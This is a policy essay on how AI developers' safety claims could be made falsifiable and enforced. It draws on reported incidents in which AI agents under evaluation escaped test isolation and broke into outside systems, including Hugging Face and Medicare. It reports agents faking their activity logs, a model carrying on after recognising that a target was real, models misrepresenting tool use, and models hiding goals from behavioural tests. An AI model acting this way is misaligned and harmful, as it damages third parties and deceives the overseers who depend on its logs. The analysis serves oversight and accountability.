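Anthropic is not known to have made any public claim about how well it had isolated these tests. It did tell Claude that there was no internet access in the instructions for each test. Staff at Anthropic and its testing partner believed this, so the statement was an honest error, but they hadn't checked it carefully. A group of American states made the same complaint about OpenAI in an August letter, writing that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General,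 2026).

### What they said afterwards

When OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, it still wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". A week later, it added that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of that breach.

In the second statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its findings were limited to the review "to date", but it didn't say how it measured severity or scale. The Medicare breach had happened more than five weeks earlier, though OpenAI may not have known about it yet. When the breach came to light, it did not clearly contradict the statement, because the agent had done much less at Medicare than at Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI was still saying that it had found nothing close to the July incident. An Australian official could have read all these statements without suspecting that an agent had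 entered a government system.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, probably because it didn't know about it, and another 29 to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, although OpenAI was reviewing billions of agent runs at the time. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but his government took nine days to tell his office and another four to tell the public.

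OpenAI also kept quiet about the German wiki. Its officials knew about the incident weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report described by Calcalist. Congressman Pat Ryan says he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that it refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki incident. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI also promised a framework within weeks. A law against misleading statements would not have forced OpenAI to reply to the letter, because refusing to answer is not a false statement.

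Anthropic was much quicker, telling the public within a week of finding its incidents. It also described them favourably, as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Some of its evidence suggests otherwise, because in all four runs against one company, Claude eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic published that detail itself, so readers can reject its interpretation. OpenAI judged its own models more harshly, concluding that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

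Most of the evidence about what OpenAI's managers knew before July still comes from the company itself. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour over 18 days, but the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes its wording in the entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must not mislead anyone about whether they are following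 it.

The definitions greatly narrow the first rule. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the rule doesn't cover a model trained with fewer, however capable it is.

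Suppose a developer falsely says that its agents cannot leave their test environment. If the worst likely result is a stolen database, the statement probably isn't about catastrophic risk. But if the developer has described the same safeguard in its framework, it may have misled people about whether it follows the framework, which is a separate violation.

The law also makes an exception for any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone is not enough. No court is known to have interpreted the exception, but earlier official reassurances suggest how it might work. Ben Bernanke's statement that the subprime problem was likely to be "contained" would probably have qualified, because he believed it and his colleagues' private forecasts broadly agreed with him. NASA's managers may have been just as sincere when they put the risk of losing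 a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, but they had no analysis to support the number. The test looks close to negligence, the standard the SEC applied to Boeing.

Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare a public statement with what the company left out, as historians can compare Bernanke's testimony with the Fed's transcripts.

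### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, an official at the office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

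Most categories require actual harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Two weeks after Snow spoke, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is arguably deception of the developer. Snow may still have been right, because the law also requires the agents' behavior to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

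Reporting the breach to the state would have told the public little, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Legislators also softened the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they added the good-faith exception and changed the definition of some kinds of incident to cover only those that cause harm. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. They send the state confidential summaries instead.

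### Whistleblowers, penalties and the first complaint

An employee may know that a safety statement is false long before an outsider could prove it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. But legislators removed these protections for contractors, and an engineer whose job is ordinary network security might not qualify.

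Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. If a company repeated the same false sentence in several places, the total penalty would depend heavily on whether a court counted one violation or several.

The first known complaint came in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low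 the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. Any law that holds companies to promises they write themselves is weak in such cases, because a company that uses vague wording has an easier defence than one that sets a clear threshold and misses it.

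The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not say whether it would investigate the complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August to strengthen the law. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

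### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act. It would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The table lists the New York terms that the governor's office announced at the signing.

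The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | State can sue over false statements | Fines for misleading the European Commission when it asks for information |
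| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Europe has much larger fines and can fine a developer for giving the Commission false information in answer to a formal request, but California's ban also covers what a developer tells the public. European incident reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the wiki incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply to internal evaluations.

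The Medicare breach probably wasn't reportable under any of the three sets of rules. If it had been, and the deadlines had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of it, a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's rules, 17 August under the European code, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 27 August under California's rules. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September.

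### Consumer-protection cases

American authorities can also use older laws against deceiving consumers, which cover far more than catastrophes. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

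The FTC can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. For a first violation of this general rule, it usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine. The FTC can also confirm that it is investigating a company without accusing it of breaking the law.

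States have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face breach. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state's claims included fraudulent misrepresentation and that it sought up to $10,000 per violation. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that in August Alabama issued a subpoena over the breach and a group of states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to it.

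On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Iowa has also sued. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits mainly allege that ChatGPT has harmed children and given dangerous advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models, which one suit calls "cyberhacking agents". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

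OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, would keep improving them, and was reviewing its misaligned models. A spokesperson added that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

No court has ruled on these allegations. To win on the testing claim, the states will probably have to show that particular statements misled consumers about the product they were using. The July breach involved an internal research model and an outside company, so it is hard to use as evidence of whether OpenAI had tested ChatGPT well enough for a family in Idaho.

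Attorneys general also have interests that can affect what they say, and many of them are elected. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall alleged a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI's later account suggests that the company had some oversight, but that staff misjudged the warnings they received from it.

### What a share sale adds

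Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. American fraud rules already apply when a private company sells shares, but a public offering adds a stricter one. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers, is false or misleading on an important point. They don't have to show that the company was dishonest or even careless. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable unless they show that they investigated properly.

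A rating such as "low" is an opinion, which makes it harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. If a developer's registration statement called catastrophic risk "low" without mentioning that an outside reviewer had rejected the supporting argument, investors who later lost money would have a plausible claim.

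Companies can also mislead investors by saying that a problem "could" occur when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of possible security problems when it already knew of one. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents have broken into outside systems takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that the agents could do so.

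Securities law, however, protects investors, who don't need the same information as everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company lowers the expected value of their investment by about 1%. A lawyer might call that immaterial, but a 1% chance of death would matter to the people the catastrophe would kill. Medicare patients couldn't sue under Section 11 unless they had also bought shares.

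### What governments said

When Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, he also offered a reassurance: "No personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He made a definite claim but marked it as provisional, so a later discovery could correct it without showing that he had lied. Government staff were also concerned about timing, as OpenAI presumably was. The tabled messages show them worrying that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

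President Trump's statements that autumn contained fewer claims that people could check. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported that by early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't put the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

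Changing one's mind about a new danger can be a sign of honesty, but Trump gave no probability in any of these remarks, so a listener couldn't tell whether he now thought the danger was greater or had only changed his tone. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the change by itself, since it had been public for almost two months when Trump used the word "hoax".

The federal government may also reassure people without making a statement. In June, Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to explain how the framework works. If a company releases a model after federal testing, people may assume that officials found it safe, even though the public can't see what officials tested or whether any result would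 have made them object. European bank supervisors left investors in a similar position in 2009, when they kept their first stress test secret. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping some findings secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the rules of the test.

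## How to write and enforce an AI safety claim that can be proved wrong

A court can hardly enforce a ban on misleading statements against a company that has said only that a risk is "very low", because those words fit almost any number. A developer could be much clearer in less than a page. The statement below is from an invented company and covers the first half of 2027.

| Part | What the company publishes |
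|---|---|
| Event | One of our models, acting without permission, plays an essential part in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. |
| Models and uses | Every model we have trained, including those that only our staff use, with whatever safeguards are running at the time. |
| Period | The model acts between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The harm may follow up to two years later. |
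| Probability | 1 in 2,500, with a plausible range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. |
| Evidence | Past logs suggest that our agents will break into about two outside computer systems in this period, over 10 million runs. Our staff judge that one such break-in in 5,000 would lead to the event. That last figure is an opinion, not a measurement. |
| What would change the estimate | Five break-ins: we explain the excess in public within 30 days. Seven: we withdraw the estimate and put our agents to no new uses until the panel accepts a new one. |
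| Who decides | A panel of three people whom an independent evaluator appoints. We cannot overrule it. |
| Review | 15 July 2027, whatever has happened. |

The figures for deaths and damage match California's definition of a catastrophe. The company includes models that only its staff use because a model of that kind did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It allows for delayed harm because a model could plant a flaw in software long before anyone exploits it.

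A safety claim should also specify which models it covers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want a leading AI conference to make researchers list every safety claim in a paper and state its scope, including which version of a model they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running, and what remains uncertain. Otherwise a company can test one version and release another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the model in use has the same code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as the one tested.

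*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends reporting test results as an "observed rate" and keeping the word "probability" for calibrated estimates. A model that misbehaves in none of 3,000 tests has an observed rate of zero, but by the rule of three, its true rate under the same conditions could still be 1 in 1,000. The rate may be higher outside the laboratory.

Because the company shows that it calculated 1 in 2,500 as 2 × 1/5,000, readers can substitute their own figures, which they couldn't do if it had only called the risk "very low". Someone who thinks one break-in in 500 would end in disaster, rather than one in 5,000, would get 1 in 250. A critic could still call 1 in 2,500 falsely precise, since half of the calculation rests on opinion.

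*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers now choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and then judge their own safeguards sufficient. The outside panel addresses only the last of these problems, by taking over the judging. Governments should decide whether a 1 in 2,500 risk is tolerable.

### Forecasting smaller failures

Waiting would not test the company's estimate. If the true risk were a hundred times higher, the period would still pass without a catastrophe 96% of the time. Break-ins are more useful because there are enough of them to count.

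Suppose that seven occur. If break-ins happen independently and at a steady average rate λ, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of two break-ins, the chance of seven or more is about 0.5%, so the claim fails.

| Break-ins | Chance of at least this many if the true average is 2 | If it is 4 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
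| 3 | 32% | 76% | 97% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 11% | 55% |

A threshold of seven almost never flags an honest company because of bad luck, but it also misses most companies whose true average is twice their forecast. The invented company therefore has to explain itself at five.

Break-ins may not be independent. They can cluster, as earthquakes do, because agents that share a flaw can all exploit it in the same week. The panel can count linked break-ins as one, or the company can publish a wider distribution. For example, a geometric distribution with the same average of two gives a probability of about 6% for seven or more break-ins. The company has to choose its distribution beforehand so that it can't use clustering as an excuse after a bad half-year.

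The forecast should also be proportional to the number of runs. If customers use the agents three times as much as planned, the company should expect six break-ins, and seven would not be surprising.

Seven break-ins also raise the catastrophe estimate from 2 × 1/5,000 to 7 × 1/5,000, or about 1 in 700, unless the company can persuade the panel otherwise. Counting break-ins doesn't test the 1 in 5,000, which is the estimated chance that a break-in leads to catastrophe. The company could stage break-ins to see whether its staff contain them, but staff would have to contain about 15,000 in a row to support that figure, so it will remain a judgement for a long time.

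### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

OpenAI has tried something close to this for ordinary misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools. The researchers used the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They filed the forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, in a public registry that records the filing date.

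OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts for several models were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2.

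They also compared their forecasts with a trivial rule, that the new model would misbehave just as often as the last one. Their method did better than the rule on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It was more useful when rates changed by at least half, coming closer than the rule on eight of those 11 behaviours. Without this comparison, a reader might have credited the method with predicting that little would change.

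The researchers filed their first forecasts in the registry on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the results. They later found and corrected a copying error that had made their method look better than it was. The researchers disclosed both changes, and readers can check them against the dated filings.

The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it can't directly assess the risk of catastrophes. It also relies on private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, to see whether outsiders could do it. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an outsider to catch a badly wrong forecast.

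### What must follow a failed forecast

Many developers have already made "if-then commitments" that depend on what their models can do. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer would strengthen security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can attach the same kind of commitment to a forecast.

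The consequences should grow with the evidence. A company that correctly forecasts an average of two break-ins will still have five or more about one time in twenty, so shutting down its agents at five would often punish bad luck. Requiring a public explanation at that point would do little harm to an honest company. At seven, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the company should stop expanding until it understands what went wrong. Only the panel should be able to lift that restriction, because NASA's booster manager waived his own launch constraint six times.

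A company could also avoid being proved wrong by rewriting its promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Developers did not clearly announce 64% of the changes that mattered, or 30% under a more lenient standard. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers announced these less often than changes that strengthened one. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did the first round of classification and no second person checked it independently.

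The EU and California both regulate revisions to AI developers' safety policies, but neither requires developers to list every change. Zhu argues that both should. A marked-up copy showing each deletion and addition would meet that requirement, and Anthropic has published one with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2.

### Ways to pass without being safe

Once money or permission depends on a count, a company has reasons to improve the count instead of the models.

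| Trick | Check |
|---|---|
| Search less | Report the search effort, and let outsiders plant test cases |
| Narrow the definition | Fix it in advance, and let the panel rule on doubtful cases |
| Predict only easy things | Let outsiders choose some of the questions |
| Forecast too many incidents | Treat a very low count as a failure too |

Of the ways a company can keep its reported count low, searching less is the hardest for outsiders to detect. A company whose agents average seven break-ins will report about two if its staff notice only three in ten. It should therefore publish how many runs it searched, what method it used and how many staff hours it spent. Public counts also depend on what people notice and report. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argues that these counts are too low because companies have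 commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only severe cases. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more people looking for incidents.

An evaluator can test how well a search team finds break-ins by planting imitations. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 imitation break-ins to the logs without telling the team, and the team finds 12. If it finds the same share of real ones, two reported break-ins suggest that about three occurred. This estimate is rough, because with only 20 imitations the team's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The estimate will also tend to be too low if real break-ins are harder to spot than the imitations.

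A company can narrow a definition without announcing it. For example, it might decide that entering a system without copying any data is not a break-in. If it has a good reason to change the definition, it can report the count under both the old and new definitions for a year.

A company could also predict that twenty very unlikely events won't happen, then advertise a perfect record. An evaluator can prevent this by writing fifty questions, making the company answer all of them, and then choosing which to publish and score. The evaluator should also compare the company's answers with those given by a trivial rule, as the OpenAI researchers did.

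If a company expects two break-ins but forecasts ten, its forecast is very unlikely to be proved wrong by too many break-ins. But the higher forecast would raise its published catastrophe estimate to 1 in 500. And if the average really were ten, the chance of two or fewer would be only 0.3%, so a count of two would show that the company had padded its forecast or searched poorly.

Penalties can make concealment worse. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of AI training. In the model, penalizing only the cheating that a monitor detects can favour hidden cheating, and rewarding honest reports can help.

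### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts, such as which safeguard is most likely to fail, would help attackers. A company can keep such a forecast private, publish a digital fingerprint of the text, and still prove later what it predicted. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest a related method for recording which version of an AI system a company is running.

The company writes its forecast in a file, adds a long random string and runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns any file into 64 characters. It posts those characters on a dated register that it doesn't control. On the agreed day it releases the file, and anyone can run the formula again and check the result against the posted characters. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file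 that matches. The random string stops outsiders from finding the forecast early by running the formula on "0", "1", "2" and so on until a result matches.

A dishonest company could seal ten forecasts and open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the register should number every forecast and give each an opening date, and any forecast the company fails to open should count as wrong. If publishing the text would still be dangerous on that date, the evaluator can open it privately and publish only the score. Sealed forecasts can help hold a company to account, but they can't warn the public, who learn nothing from them until that date.

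Secrecy should also limit what a company may conclude. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers publish their evidence by default and show it to a confidential panel if publication would be dangerous. If even the panel can't see the evidence, the researchers may mention the claim only as background, not as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold. Reviewers could challenge a request for secrecy, and the conference could reject the paper if the request was made in bad faith. A conference has no power over risk reports that companies put on their own websites, but a regulator could adopt the same rule.

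### Who could enforce the claim

| Enforcer | Evidence it relies on | What it can impose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | What the company publishes | Loss of customers, staff and trust | Vague promises leave nothing to check |
| Independent evaluators | Internal records the company shares | A public verdict | The company limits access or picks a lenient evaluator |
| Statutory penalties | Whatever investigators can demand | Fines and court orders | Narrow definitions, low maximum fines, long delays |
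| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Nothing directly, but they alert others | Staff fear dismissal, or never notice |
| Insurance | What insurers ask for before giving cover | Higher premiums or no cover | Insurers exclude the largest losses |
| Money in escrow | The panel's count | Loss of the deposit | The company hides incidents to keep the money |
| Forecasting markets | Whatever traders know | A public price that contradicts the company | Too few traders, especially on rare disasters |

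Reputation alone has not led AI companies to show consistently that they keep their safety promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises that the White House obtained from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, so a company with a low score may have kept its promises without publishing the evidence. Customers can't tell whether it has, so Wang and colleagues want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that a company had met it.

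Evaluators can see more, and Brundage and colleagues propose that they state how much. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, which nobody can yet achieve, auditors could rule out significant deception. Audit findings would lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, and a new body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain work from such a system, but the new body would oversee those organisations too.

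Behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims, however good the evaluator's access. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They want evaluators to look inside models as well, partly with linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An independent body would set the minimum score beforehand, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the model failed. However, a company could train a model to satisfy the probe.

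Seth and Sankarapu's title slightly overstates the case. As with Anthropic's checks, clean results still make a hidden goal less likely, and a company can express that as a probability. They also list three findings that would change their minds within two or three years, which is more than most developers do for their safety claims.

Whistleblowers can expose what a company has kept from its evaluator. Scher and Thiergart, writing about agreements between countries, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal important omissions. A company's report of two break-ins is much more believable if any of a hundred engineers could earn a large reward by proving there was a third.

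Insurers lose money if they believe a false reassurance, so they have a reason to check. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets its premiums partly by what it finds. But insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. Trout proposes that governments require the few leading AI developers to carry about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover, and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries, which would do little monitoring.

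The market is nowhere near that. Policies written specifically for AI liability pay out at most $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. After talking to insurers, Trout thought a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a premium of 6–10% of that amount, compared with at most about 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Premiums are a poor forecast for now because insurers also charge for their uncertainty about the risk, so one that charges 8% doesn't necessarily think there is an 8% chance of a claim.

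The worst losses for insurers are those that hit many policyholders at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

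### Putting the company's own money at risk

Suppose the company deposits $100 million with a third party and forfeits it if seven or more break-ins occur, without anyone having to prove what the company believed. If its true average is two, it expects to lose about $0.5 million. If it privately expects seven and publishes two, it expects to lose $55 million. Unlike the threat of larger penalties for Boeing after a crash, the deposit influences even a company that is certain no catastrophe will happen.

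The danger is that staff will conceal the seventh break-in because reporting it would cost $100 million. If a concealed break-in has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment must exceed $500 million to make reporting cheaper on average. Bounties for whistleblowers would help by raising the chance of discovery.

Researchers have proposed several arrangements of this kind. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that a company operating an AI agent lose part of a bond when the agent does verified harm. In return, the company's liability would be capped at the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out rules for holding payments and collateral when customers hire AI agents for individual tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt escrow, though it discusses governments rather than companies. A depositor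 can wait until its money is returned and then break its promise, and any sum that is politically possible may be small beside the gains from powerful AI. Both problems would also apply to a developer.

A forecasting market would let outsiders who doubt the company's forecast bet against it. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price roughly indicates how likely they think the event is. The company's forecast implies a price of half a cent for a contract on "seven or more break-ins by 30 June". If it traded at 12 cents, journalists and regulators would know that somebody disagreed with the forecast and was willing to risk money on it.

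A prediction market on the catastrophe itself would work badly. The fair price of a contract paying $1 would be 0.04 cents, which is too little to attract careful traders, and the $1 might be worth little to the winner after the event. In a market on break-ins, a trader could profit by causing one.

### What regulators should promise about their own statements

Officials also reassure people, sometimes just by letting a product go on sale. A regulator that tests AI models should publish what it tested, what it didn't, and which result would have made it object. For example, it could write, "We spent ten days testing whether this model could help a novice make a biological weapon. We would have asked for a delay if it had helped more than a search engine does. We did not test whether it deceives its developer."

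Seth and Sankarapu want laws to be equally explicit about what behavioural tests and paperwork can establish, so that nobody treats such evidence as proof that a model has no hidden aims.

Regulators should also forecast incidents, stating the probability and the period covered, and publish their forecasting record every year. Someone else should score the forecasts, because a regulator that has approved a model has a reason to defend it, as the FAA had with the 737 MAX. A regulator could also promise to correct a statement within a fixed number of days of learning that it was wrong. That promise will be easier to keep if the regulator has already arranged support for the people the correction would hurt.

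### Should the law protect honest forecasts?

If a company publishes a risk estimate of "1 in 2,500", lawyers can use that exact figure against it after a disaster, so its own lawyers will prefer that it say "very low" or nothing at all.

Under a 1995 American securities law, investors generally can't sue over a company's forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A similar rule for AI safety might lead companies to publish more numbers, but it would also excuse carelessness, because a company that never looked for break-ins could sincerely forecast that there would be none.

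A narrower rule would protect a company from liability for a wrong forecast only if its published number matched the one it used internally and it had disclosed the evidence against the forecast. The company would remain liable for any harm its models caused. Under such a rule, the New York Fed could have published its estimate of an 85% chance of continued growth in 2007 without fear of liability.

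California's good-faith exception covers both vague and precise statements. Legislators could make vagueness the legally riskier choice by limiting the exception to claims that state a probability and a time period and name an outside party to judge them.

Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith and follow good practice, provided that either the developer or the auditor is still liable. They warn that giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would make things worse.

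Legal protection may also do less to make companies candid than they suggest. Suppose that publishing its forecast would add $1 billion to the company's legal bill after a catastrophe. If the company believes its own estimate of 1 in 2,500, the expected cost is $400,000, which is trivial for a leading AI developer. A company that still refuses to publish without legal protection may be more worried about embarrassment or competitors, which protection would not address, or it may privately believe the risk is higher. In either case, legislators would have to require the forecast as well as protect it.
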